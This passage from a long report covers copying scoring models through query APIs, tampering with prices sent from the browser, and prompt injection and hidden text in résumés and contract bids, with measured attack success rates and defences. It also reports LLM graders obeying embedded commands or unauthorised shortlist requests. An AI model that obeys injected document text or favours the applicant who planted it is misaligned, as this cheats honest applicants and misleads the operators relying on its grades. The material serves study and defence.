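For example, suppose the imaginary applicant has a 5 percent chance of making a claim, and the chance rises to 8 percent when the stranger adds a past accident. The weight of an accident is then

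ln(0.08 / 0.92) − ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.50

which means that an accident raises the odds of a claim by about 65 percent.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that it was practical to copy a model by querying it on commercial services that hosted models for customers. They attacked only models they had trained themselves. Copying a logistic regression with two outcomes took 41 queries on average, and the copies matched the originals' answers on every input they tested.

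They also copied decision trees, which take each applicant through a series of questions to an endpoint called a leaf. The service returned a confidence figure with each prediction, and most leaves had their own figure. The researchers changed one field at a time and watched for a new figure, which meant the applicant had reached a different leaf. They then located the threshold by repeated halving, as in the mileage example. Copying a tree trained on 1,000 German credit records took 1,722 queries, or 1,150 when the service also accepted forms with blank fields. The faster attack took about ten and a half minutes.

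### Rounding, rate limits and noise

The simplest defence is to return less information. Tramèr and colleagues found that an attacker who saw only a logistic regression's decisions needed about 2,050 queries on average to copy it, 50 times as many as an attacker who also saw its probabilities. A less exact method needed 827 queries for a copy that agreed with the original more than 99 percent of the time.

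Rounding is a compromise between the two. If the calculator in the accident example rounded to whole percentages, the 5 could be anything from 4.5 to 5.5 and the 8 anything from 7.5 to 8.5, so the weight of an accident could be anywhere between about 0.33 and 0.68. An attacker could narrow this range by repeating the comparison with other imaginary applicants. In the tests by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on attacks on regression models with several outcomes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still worked far better than attacks that used only decisions. Most of the decision trees were easier to protect, since rounding to three or four places seriously weakened the attack.

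Rounding helps an insurer less when the calculator returns a price. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding the confidence figures did nothing to protect decision trees that predict a number, because the number itself identified each leaf. An insurer could round its prices to the nearest $50, but customers would notice, and a price difference large enough to be worth lying for would probably still be visible.

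Rate limits spread an attacker's queries over more time but don't reduce the number needed. The last column of this table assumes a limit of ten queries a day.

| Target | What the calculator returns | Queries | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mileage step, to within 100 miles | Whether the price changed | 8 | 1 |
| Logistic regression with 20 inputs | Exact probability | 21 | 3 |
| Logistic regressions in the 2016 tests (average) | Decision only | about 2,050 | 205 |
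| German credit tree | Prediction and confidence | 1,722 | 173 |
| German credit tree, with blank fields allowed | Prediction and confidence | 1,150 | 115 |

A limit of ten queries a day would therefore give a decision tree considerable protection but do almost nothing for a simple scorecard that returns exact probabilities. That protection depends on how well the operator can recognise queries from the same person, since an attacker who can pose as 20 customers would copy the tree in about six days.

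Random noise has a similar effect. If the calculator adds a fresh random error to each answer, an attacker can ask the same question many times and average the answers. Averaging n answers divides the typical error by √n, so removing nine tenths of it takes 100 repeats. The 21-query attack would then need 2,100 queries, or 210 days at ten a day. An operator can prevent the averaging by always giving the same answer to the same question, though an attacker could still vary the question slightly. Noise is awkward in insurance because two identical customers would get different prices and the insurer would have to explain why.

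Real quote tools differ from the hosted models of 2016 in ways that can make copying harder or easier. Insurers take some inputs from credit files and driving records, which a stranger can't set at will. But many car insurance tariffs multiply a base price by a factor for each answer, and dividing one quote by another reveals that factor. If changing one answer raises a quote from $1,000 to $1,150, the factor is 1.15. The experiments measure how many queries it takes to copy a model under known conditions, but they don't show how often competitors or fraudsters copy insurers' prices.

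### Explanations that help to copy a model

Some services return an explanation with each score. How much this helps someone to copy the model depends on the kind of explanation.

The most revealing kind of answer states the smallest change that would have altered the decision. A linear model separates the people it accepts from those it refuses with a flat boundary. The shortest route to that boundary meets it at a right angle, so one precise answer reveals both a point on the boundary and the direction it faces. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, credits Otto and colleagues with showing that one such answer can be enough to recover a whole linear model.

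*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, also describes a method that copied decision trees exactly, often with orders of magnitude fewer queries than the 2016 technique. But *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method needs the nearest change within a region the attacker chooses, which few real services offer.

Magara and colleagues studied SHAP and LIME, two common explanation tools that rank the fields that mattered most to a decision. LIME also shows the band that each value falls into, such as an income between $40,000 and $60,000. An earlier attack, Autolycus, used the rankings to decide which fields to change and the bands to decide how far to change them. The researchers tested the two kinds of information separately on six datasets and five types of model, using 100 to 1,000 queries per attack.

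The rankings gave no consistent advantage over choosing fields at random. The bands raised the copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points. But by default, LIME sets its bands so that each holds a quarter of the people in a background dataset, so anyone with similar data can calculate nearly the same bands without querying the service.

The researchers then built an attack that used no explanations. It worked out its own bands, tried a wider variety of applicants and searched for the boundary between pairs of applicants that the model had treated differently. On data with numerical fields, its copies agreed with the original models 16.3 percentage points more often than copies made by Autolycus without the service's bands, and 7.0 points more often than copies made by Autolycus with them. Hiding the bands alone therefore gives an operator little protection.

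The advantage varied widely. For a logistic regression that sorted records into 17 kinds of crop, the new attack reached 91.6 percent agreement, compared with 80.4 percent for Autolycus with the bands and 39.5 percent without. For a decision tree that recognised handwritten digits, it reached only 49.6 percent. The new attack did slightly worse than Autolycus on data made up entirely of categories, which are common on insurance forms. The attacker also knew the type of model, had a few realistic inputs and received probabilities with each answer.

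A general-purpose attack isn't always the best one. The crop model had seven inputs and 17 outcomes, so it had 17 × (7 + 1) = 136 unknown numbers. If the service returned unrounded probabilities, the equations from 2016 should recover such a model exactly in about 136 queries. The new attack used up to 1,000 queries and produced an imperfect copy.

These results are mildly reassuring about the short lists of reasons that come with many credit scores, like the ones Experian's interface returned. Such lists resemble rankings, which did little to help copy a model.

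### Changes that the server should refuse

A user can read anything that a server sends to the browser, as the thieves did with the masked licence numbers, and can also change anything that the browser sends back. Suppose a quote page calculates a premium of $1,150 on the customer's computer and sends that figure to the insurer at checkout. A customer with some technical knowledge could change it to $850 without giving a false answer on the form. A user could also change a risk score that a page stores on their device between steps.

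The server therefore has to ignore the price it receives and recalculate it, using its own copy of the rule and the credit data it obtained itself, although this doesn't catch false answers. It also has to reject impossible answers, even if the form would never allow them, because an attacker can bypass the form. A test of the interface should try both an altered price and impossible answers.

The documented failures of this kind led to leaks. Experian's interface accepted an impossible date of birth, and the New York forms accepted birth dates that didn't belong to the person named. There is no public case of someone lowering an insurance premium by changing the figure in transit. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since an insurer that discovered such a case would have little reason to publicise it.

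### What wrong scores did at Equifax

The best evidence of how altered scores would affect decisions comes from Equifax's accidental coding error of March 2022. Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax* reports that the wrong scores led lenders and insurers to charge more for some loans and policies. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that Equifax estimated the error affected about 76,000 New Yorkers, while the Attorney General counted more than 77,000. New York reached its own settlement with the company for $725,000, or less than $10 for each New Yorker affected.

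Such an error can have a large effect on the scale of the invented insurer described earlier, where 15 points double the odds. A customer with a true score of 630 has odds of 80 to 1 and an expected cost of about $617. If the insurer receives a score 25 points too low, at 605, the odds appear to be about 25 to 1 and the expected cost about $1,900. An insurer with a cut-off of 620 would refuse this customer, and one that priced by score would charge about three times too much. Real scores use other scales, but a score that is too low would still make the customer look riskier. The honest customer loses money here and has no easy way to find out why the quote was high.

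Recalculating the scores would not have protected every lender. Equifax also sold data used to calculate scores, such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, and the error made some of this data wrong. The CFPB found that scores other companies calculated from it may have been wrong too. A lender could therefore have made the wrong decision even if its own model worked correctly.

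In a separate mistake that March, Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. It corrected the code on 12 April but didn't finish removing the duplicates until at least November.

### Connectors for AI agents

In 2026 Moody's, which sells risk models to insurers, introduced a connector that lets AI agents find and use the functions of its Intelligent Risk Platform. AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The connector follows the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI systems to outside tools. In *The next chapter of insurance risk analytics*, Cherlopalli and Cropper write that insurers and brokers already on the platform can start building on the connector, and that the platform's controls on governance, security and the origin of data still apply. Both work on Moody's products, so this is the seller's description,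 not an independent test.

The connector is a new means of access, and the announcement describes no attack on it. Its users are existing customers, so it isn't open to strangers as a public quote form is. The Travelers portal is a closer comparison, because the thieves there used a real agent's login. Someone who took over an insurer's account could use software to send thousands of queries in the time a person needs to send a few.

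Such queries would be hard to spot by volume alone, because one application on the platform processes more than 40 billion risks or locations a month. A per-account limit based on each customer's normal use would probably catch more of them than a limit on total traffic.

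## Language models that score applications and bids, 2025 to 2026

When a language model grades an application, the applicant can try to manipulate the score through the text of the document. This doesn't require querying the model first, as learning a quote calculator's rule does. Most measurements of what applicants can gain this way come from hiring, where employers use language models to screen résumés. There is less research on bids for contracts, although buyers feed similar documents into similar software.

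### Why a document can steer the model that grades it

A scorecard keeps its scoring rule separate from the applicant's data, so an applicant can enter a false income but cannot change how many points income is worth. A language model receives the operator's instructions and the applicant's document together as one text, called a prompt. The operator may ask for a score from 0 to 100 against a list of requirements, and the document follows in the same ordinary language. Only the wording and perhaps a few markers separate the instructions from the document, so the model may treat a sentence in the document as one of its instructions.

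The risk grows when a program collects text from several places. In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Duke University computer scientist Neil Gong says that a single untrusted source lets an attacker manipulate the whole prompt.

Applicants can also hide text in a PDF that human readers don't see but the model may receive. A PDF stores characters together with instructions for drawing them. Software that extracts the text often collects every character, including any in tiny type or in the same colour as the background.

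Data injection uses this gap by hiding a list of skills that the software counts as evidence. It also works on older programs that only match keywords. The applicant may be lying about the hidden skills, or may have them and want to match more searches, so data injection can be either lying or tuning.

### The hireEZ study

The best evidence of how often people do this comes from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the company for hidden text. Some came from a hireEZ product that matches candidates to jobs, and the rest came from the systems employers use to store applications.

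| | Matching product | Employers' systems |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Flagged for hidden injections | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Data injection, share of those flagged | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| Instructions, share of those flagged | 9.5% | 4.3% |

The researchers built two detectors. The first uses visual rules to flag very small type, text that nearly matches its background and areas that show almost no ink. A language model then reads only the flagged excerpts and decides whether each is an attempt at manipulation or a formatting accident. The second gives a multimodal model an image of each page and the extracted text, and the model looks for words that appear in the text but not in the image.

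Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés from the matching product, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Visual rules only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The visual-rule detector flagged 517 + 276 = 793 résumés. If the samples are typical, the share of its flags that were correct is

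(517 + 0.60 × 276) / 793 ≈ 86 percent

The same calculation gives about 93 percent for page comparison. False alarms from the visual rules were often decorative text or watermark fragments. The page-comparison model sometimes classified visible text as hidden. The visual-rule detector took 1.35 seconds and cost a hundredth of a cent per résumé, compared with about 25 seconds and 1.3 cents for page comparison, so the researchers used the visual rules on the full collection.

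General-purpose detectors did badly. In a test on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden injections, PromptArmor found 7 of the injections and PromptGuard found 5. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged nearly every résumé. These tools examine only the text, where a hidden list of skills looks the same as a visible one. However, both new detectors had already caught all 100 of the injections used in the test, so the comparison can't show what the new detectors miss.

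Zhang and colleagues are probably right to call their figure of about 1 percent a lower bound, but it could be off in either direction. Removing the false alarms, which made up 14 percent of the flagged résumés, would reduce the share to about 0.9 percent. But if 3 percent of the unflagged résumés had contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 of them would still have had about a 5 percent chance of containing none. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from just under 1 percent to about 4 percent.

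In the employers' systems, the share stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024, then fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, the share also fell, from about 1.5 percent in mid-2024 to about 1.0 percent in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity encouraged the rise and that fear of getting caught explains the fall, but they didn't test either explanation.

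Kingery reports that the number of résumés with hidden text still grew sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Since their share fell by a third, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the growth in applications, and it doesn't show that applicants became more inclined to hide text.

Only about 140 of the résumés, roughly 1 in 1,400, contained hidden instructions. Most of these combined several techniques, and none contained the computer-generated strings of characters that researchers use to attack a particular model. Hidden data was already common in 2019, before many employers used language models. It may also work more reliably than hidden instructions, because screening software often sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education and may discard a command in the process.

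The study doesn't show whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job, because the researchers had no hiring decisions to compare and chose not to test attacks on live systems. They also can't tell which applicants hid text deliberately. Tianlong Chen, a co-author who was hireEZ's chief AI scientist when it collected the data, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates that already contained hidden text. Because hireEZ has built both detectors into its products, it benefits if the problem looks serious, but the hand checks give good reason to believe the basic count.

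### What a sentence of self-praise gains

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used invented résumés to measure how injected text affects rankings. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini ranked ten candidates for an IT support job. The researchers added one short sentence to a résumé. It either praised the candidate in general terms or told the model to prefer that candidate, and it mentioned no new qualification.

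In one set of tests, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In another, half had ten years and half had five. The table gives the average number of places a candidate gained by adding a sentence when no other candidate did.

| Model and sentence | Equal rivals | Mixed field, 10 years' experience | Mixed field, 5 years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, praise | 4.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
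| DeepSeek, command | 4.1 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, praise | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, command | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The average position in a field of ten equals is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. With DeepSeek, either the praise or the command produced a gain close to that. Praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's rankings, but a command had a much larger one.

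Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection works less well on average when candidates differ in quality. That holds for most of their tests but not for commands to DeepSeek. If the model normally ranked the five more experienced candidates first, a less experienced one would start in eighth place on average. A gain of 6.5 places would raise that candidate's average rank to about 1.5, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience.

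The advantage shrinks as more candidates add a sentence, and with DeepSeek it nearly disappears once about 80 percent of them do. There are only ten places, so a candidate can gain one only if another loses it, and adding a sentence gives no advantage when everyone does it. The same result holds in strategic classification when applicants are equally good at manipulating their data.

Hidden text helps an applicant less when competitors also use it, but this gives employers little reassurance at present. If 1 percent of applicants hide text, one who does so while competing with nine others has about a 91 percent chance of being the only one. The effect also depends on the engine ranking applicants against each other. An engine that grades each document separately and accepts everyone above a cut-off could accept all ten.

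The experiment used only one job description and measured quality only by years of experience. Real applicants differ in many more ways, which could make a sentence of praise matter less. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model that newer ones surpassed long ago.

### Differences between models

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of attack. In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tried 15 kinds of hidden text on 13 models that were reviewing scientific papers. They tested the open models on 200 documents and the commercial models on 50 of these. Some were conference templates with no scientific content, which no competent reviewer would accept.

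The most effective attack raised Mistral Small's acceptance rate by 86 percentage points, and another raised that of Google's open model Gemma 3 by 82. The largest increases for commercial models were 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5. No attack raised the acceptance rate of GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini. Size didn't explain the difference, since the open model Qwen3 resisted most attacks that worked on Gemma 3, which is similar in size.

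Two attacks raised GPT-5-mini's average score by 1.6 and 1.8 points out of 35 without getting any more papers accepted. An increase of that size would do no harm where everyone above a cut-off passes and nobody is near it, but it could decide the winner in a close contest for one contract. Invented claims that other experts admired the paper backfired, lowering the scores from several models.

Sahoo and colleagues assume a "lazy reviewer" who relays the model's verdict without inspecting the document. Their figures measure how much the model's assessment changes, and a careful human could reject many of the papers it accepted.

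*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 papers on the security of models that grade text. The percentages below come from studies that defined success differently, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Attack | Model giving the grade | Highest reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A few words added to any text | Mistral-7B, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 | About 70% success |
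| Text optimised by computer | Llama 3 and other open models | 89 to 99% success |
| Automated search for effective wording | Gemma 3 (4B) | 73.8% success |
| Several known attacks combined | GPT-4o | About 70% success |
| Near-empty answers, such as a punctuation mark | GPT-4o, Claude 4 and others | Up to 80% wrongly approved |

One of the surveyed studies found that attacks succeeded on average 50 to 68 percent of the time against open models and 27 to 44 percent of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Attackers evaded individual defences 32 to 67 percent of the time. Committees of seven different models were the most effective defence, reducing the success rate to between 10 and 19 percent, because text that steers one model may not steer the others. But a committee costs about seven times as much to run as a single model.

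Another study in the survey found that models that score each text on its own were much easier to manipulate than models that compare two texts. This is a problem for buyers who prefer to grade every bid against a fixed scale.

Attackers can also manipulate the grading instructions. In one experiment, small edits to a rubric reduced a model's accuracy on questions of harmlessness by up to 27.9 percent without lowering its performance on standard tests. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics higher in quality than the originals. A dishonest official could in principle edit a rubric to favour a bidder. Georgia tags each grade with the version of the rubric, which would at least help an investigator find out when the wording changed.

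### Separating the document from the instructions

Operators can try to separate instructions from evidence more clearly. In November 2026, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested this in *Can AI Judge You?* on four open models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They placed requests at the top, middle or end of a résumé. These were direct requests for a place on the shortlist, claims that a manager had waived a requirement, or attempts to lower the standard of evidence.

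The researchers compared an unprotected résumé with four defences.

- A warning told the model to treat the résumé as evidence and never as instructions.
- The warning could come with markers at the start and end of the résumé.
- The researchers could also replace every space in the résumé with a special character, so that the whole text looked different from the instructions.
- Alternatively, they could encode the résumé, and the model had to decode it before reading.

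Roy and colleagues report that separating the résumé from the instructions reduced compliance with embedded requests from about 96 percent to below 6 percent. The results varied by model and defence. One of the four models rarely complied even without protection, and Nemotron kept complying when special characters marked the whole résumé. For GPT-OSS, the warning alone stopped every attack the researchers tried. An employer would therefore have to test the defence on its own model.

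They also tested requests from inside the organisation. When a user without permission asked for an unqualified candidate to go on the shortlist, the models complied about 65 percent of the time if nobody had told them who could make exceptions. Stating the permissions reduced this to 6 percent, and marking the user's text as well reduced it to about 1 percent. Most of the models still accepted exceptions from an authorised administrator. A defence that blocked all changes, including legitimate ones, would have looked just as secure in the tests with unauthorised users.

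None of these defences addresses data injection. Warning the model not to follow instructions in a résumé does not stop it from counting a hidden qualification, because it is supposed to treat qualifications as evidence. To prevent this, the operator has to compare the extracted text with the visible page, as the hireEZ detectors do, or give the model only what is visible.

### How reliably models grade honest bids

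In procurement, researchers have most directly studied whether models agree with human evaluators and with themselves. McKinley, Dohmen and Castillo compared model grades with those of procurement professionals in *Do Humans and GAI See Eye to Eye?* (*Journal of Business Logistics*, 2026). They used 123 proposals for 31 public projects that the state of Ohio ran in 2023 and 2024, according to Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers*. The projects were complex IT services contracts, and the models were OpenAI's o3, Grok-3-Mini and DeepSeek R1.

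The models mostly agreed with the professionals and gave fairly stable scores on compliance questions, such as whether a supplier had a required certificate or had included the right documents. Scores varied much more when a proposal argued that its supplier was better than the others, for example because of its experience or its plan for the work. The same proposal could get meaningfully different grades from the same prompt.

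Most serious bidders meet the minimum requirements, so the models were least steady on the questions that usually decide the winner. A good argument about added value can also win a bidder a much higher price. Timm's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* describes a contract for which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration paid a 15 percent premium to a company that promised to use an AI tool to keep documents up to date. A rival protested, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) accepted that the agency could take the tool into account.

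The Ohio study didn't involve manipulation, but varying scores make manipulation harder to notice. Suppose a model's scores for the same honest bid typically vary by 6 points, and hidden text adds 5. A single score wouldn't reveal the added points. Averaging 36 runs would reduce the typical error to 1 point, but the average would still be about 5 points too high because the hidden text would affect every run. To detect this, the buyer would have to score the visible text alone and compare the results.

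Steady compliance grades aren't necessarily correct either. Roy and colleagues removed the evidence for three required qualifications from each résumé and asked the models to check the qualifications one by one. DeepSeek noticed the missing evidence 87 percent of the time and MiniMax only 26 percent. Simple decisions were even less sensitive to the missing evidence. Nemotron gave the altered résumés lower scores in all 14 jobs but shortlisted the candidate less often in only 2 of them.

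The hiring and procurement tests used different tasks and models, so this doesn't contradict the Ohio result. But it does mean a buyer shouldn't assume every model can handle compliance checks just because three did in Ohio.

### From résumés to tenders

The mechanism should work almost the same way for bids, because buyers also receive PDF files, extract the text and put it into a prompt with grading instructions. Georgia's tool searches for a passage that answers each mandatory question, so a hidden passage written to match a question could have the same effect as a hidden skill in a résumé. NASCIO's *GA Operational Efficiency* (2025) describes the tool's evaluations as objective and defensible but lists empirical validation among its future enhancements.

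The rate of about 1 percent is much less likely to carry over to bids. Bidders are companies that often deal with the same buyer again, and they could lose future contracts or face a fraud case if a deception were proven. Several employees usually work on a bid, and any of them could report hidden text, as the whistleblowers in the defence cases reported false scores. But bidders stand to gain far more than a single job applicant. Companies can hire people to find wording that works on a particular model, and nobody found attacks of that quality among the résumés.

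The effect also depends on the number of bidders. The Ohio projects had about four bids each, so moving up one place could be enough to win. Detection is also harder in long documents. The page-comparison detector failed mainly on very long résumés, such as those over 20 pages, and a technical proposal may be much longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing such documents page by page, which would take more calls to the model.

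The legal commentary and federal guidance on AI in bidding don't describe any tender that a bidder manipulated with hidden text. This is weak evidence that none exists, because buyers who don't compare the extracted text with the visible page would be unlikely to find one. Even if hidden text were as common in bids as in résumés, a sample of 123 bids would have a 29 percent chance of containing no case. People have tried the technique in formal proceedings, though, and in May 2026 a Brazilian court imposed a sanction over hidden text in a petition.

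### Independent judgment in US federal contracts

US federal rules limit how far an agency can delegate the choice of a contractor to software. In a negotiated procurement, a named official, the source selection authority (SSA), makes the final decision. Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* quotes the federal procurement rule FAR 15.308, which requires that the decision "shall represent the SSA's independent judgment". The SSA may use analyses prepared by others but must document the reasons for the choice, including any trade-off between quality and price.

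Courts already allow the official to adopt a human team's evaluation if the record shows some independent reasoning, and an agency could argue that a model's report is no different. Tillipman answers that the official can question human evaluators about their judgments and ask them to reconsider. The agency may not know how a commercial model weighed the evidence, and its contract with the vendor may prevent it from finding out. Detailed tables and narratives can then make a record look thorough even though nobody at the agency can defend the analysis.

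Tillipman would still permit AI assistance if the tool's output gave readable reasons, followed the published criteria and linked each conclusion to the proposal, and if evaluators could reject it. These conditions would also help against manipulation, because an evaluator who follows a link to the visible page can see whether the evidence is there.

A losing bidder may struggle to prove that the agency relied on a model. In a protest over a contract for cloud services, Salient CRGT alleged that the agency had improperly used generative AI in place of its evaluators. Timm reports that the company abandoned the argument for lack of evidence. GAO denied the protest on other grounds in *Salient CRGT, Inc* (5 January 2026). The winner had higher ratings and bid about $472 million, against Salient's $550 million. The contract was an order under an existing supply schedule, which requires less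 documentation than a full negotiated procurement.

Timm, a lawyer who litigates bid protests, wrote in 2026 that no protest about AI evaluation had been decided on its merits. The limits of FAR 15.308 are therefore untested for AI. A future protester could face the same difficulty as Salient if there is no reliable record of what the model read and produced, such as an attested evaluation record.

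Separate White House budget office memos require civilian agencies to disclose "high-impact" uses of AI, those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Timm argues that grading bids clearly qualifies. In the inventories that civilian agencies published in 2026, he counted more than 50 uses of generative or related AI in procurement and administration, of which only one was labeled high-impact. Some of the others may not need the label, since searching for contract clauses affects bidders much less than rating their proposals does. But agencies classify their own tools, and bidders can't easily check whether the classifications are right.

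Under the Department of Commerce's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)*, published in 2026, agencies can require a vendor to state which AI tools it used to prepare a bid, what they contributed and how people checked the result. A vendor that doesn't answer could lose its eligibility. The framework is non-binding guidance and describes itself as an idea or opinion of the department's acquisition innovation team.

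The framework responds to a large increase in weak bids. It cites a 2024 survey in which some agencies received 40 percent more proposals, nearly 90 percent of them non-compliant. It doesn't address hidden text. Disclosing AI use would do little to prevent hidden text, because people can hide text without AI and honest vendors can use AI to write an entire bid. The framework also suggests AI detection tools, but these are designed to identify who or what wrote a passage and don't check whether it is visible on the page.

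### What a human reviewer can catch

Human review is the usual answer to all these problems, but how much it helps depends on what the reviewer sees. Kingery reports that people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions, and Georgia's evaluators can change any grade.

Someone who reads only the model's summary will miss almost all data injection, because the summary may state that a supplier holds a certificate without showing that the claim came from invisible text. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) lists summarising technical approaches and flagging compliance gaps among the ways AI could help evaluators. Hidden text could conceal a gap from the model before any evaluator looks for it, so these tasks are also open to manipulation, even though they sound safer than awarding a grade.

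The model's reasons may not reveal the problem either. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 cases in which the model's decision without the attack was not the one the attacker wanted. The attack reversed the decision in 93 of them, and in all 93 the model's justification had a new fault. In some, the model marked a requirement as met after previously marking it as unmet. A reviewer with the résumé could discover this, but a reviewer with only the summary would see a decision that seemed to match its reasons. New faults appeared in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same, so checking reasons against the document is a promising way to find successful attacks.

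A reviewer may also never see the candidate who lost out. If an employer interviews the top three of ten candidates and hidden text moves the eighth into second place, the original third candidate falls to fourth and gets no interview. The interviewers may well reject the promoted candidate as weak, but they have no reason to reconsider the one in fourth place.

The most reliable remedy is for people to read and grade the original documents before they see the model's scores. This gives up much of the time the model saves, but it is realistic for a large contract with four bidders. An employer with thousands of applicants can't do it for everyone, but could run the visual check on every document and have people examine the flagged excerpts and a random sample of rejected applications. A flag shouldn't lead to automatic rejection, because when researchers checked 100 résumés flagged only by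 the visual rules, 40 contained no hidden manipulation.

A reviewer who reads the visible page may discount a sentence of self-praise, but if that sentence has already raised the candidate in the model's ranking, the reviewer would have to rank the candidates again to undo the effect. Baxi and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny near the cut-off, where small changes matter most. Their results suggest also checking further down the ranking, since a command to DeepSeek moved weaker candidates by more than six places.

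Buyers can also rely less on written documents. The Commerce Department suggests phone interviews and oral presentations to test whether a vendor understands its submission. In the Salient procurement, the agency graded two of its five factors on oral presentations, where bidders cannot hide text.

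## Ratings of AI systems for insurers and buyers, 2025 to 2026

An AI-risk rating scores an AI system, whereas a language model that screens résumés or grades bids produces the score. Most of the new ratings are for AI agents that answer customers, move money or change software. Insurers use these ratings to decide which agents to insure and what to charge, and suppliers show them to cautious buyers.

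### Few claims and hidden exposure

Insurers normally set prices from years of past claims, but they have very few claims for AI agents, and the losses on record vary so much that their average would be almost useless to an underwriter. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites C$812 for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented and $1.5 billion for a copyright settlement by the AI company Anthropic.

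Claims data also goes out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy. The report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, and has co-authors from insurers, universities and AI labs.

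According to the report, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from "silent coverage", meaning ordinary policies, such as those for cyber attacks or professional mistakes, that neither mention nor exclude AI agents. Insurers may therefore have to pay for losses they didn't account for when setting premiums. Many are preparing to exclude AI from these policies, and CSIS reports that US state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of their requests to do so.

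To offer cover, an insurer has to tell careful customers from careless ones. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Different people answered different questions in the two surveys, so the results suggest, but do not establish, that underwriters are too optimistic.

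AIUC has a commercial interest in these warnings, as critics mentioned by Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, point out. But some of its own data is reassuring. From 2023 to 2025, its index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while its index of AI use grew about 4.5 times a year. Over two years, the number of incidents per unit of use therefore fell to

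(2 / 4.5)² ≈ 0.20

or a fifth of its earlier level. The total number of incidents still quadrupled, and AIUC considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen studied four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits and found annual growth of between 29.7 and 62.2 percent. He cautions against reading such counts as estimates of insured losses, because they also reflect changes in reporting and in AI use, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

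### How a rating enters the price

Trout and colleagues propose using test results until there are enough claims. Their pricing formula is, in essence,

premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a typical loss, and exposure is the amount of use. The adjustments cover the system's design, the customer's industry and the chance that one failure will affect many customers at once.

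In a hypothetical example, a customer-service agent handles 200,000 conversations a year, and one in 100,000 causes a loss of $50,000. The expected cost is $100,000 a year. With a profit margin of 20 percent and no adjustments, the premium is $125,000. If the insurer tested a version that fails half as often as the one in use, the premium drops to $62,500. If the customer also reports only half of the conversations, the premium drops to $31,250, although the expected cost is still $100,000. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, two moderate errors can leave the insurer with less than a third of what it needs to pay claims.

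### Four kinds of input

The companies in this market use different evidence. Some use several kinds, so the table lists each under the input that best distinguishes it.

| Input | Example | Who controls it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks and audits | AIUC, Armilla | The tester writes the tests, but the supplier chooses what to submit | The tested version differs from the one in use |
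| Live data from the customer's systems | Cowbell | The customer, who connects the systems | The riskiest systems stay unconnected |
| Public data | Klaimee | The supplier and anyone who publishes about it | A good public record hides how the agent works |
| Lawsuits | Testudo | Claimants, courts and companies that settle | Harm that never reaches a court goes uncounted |

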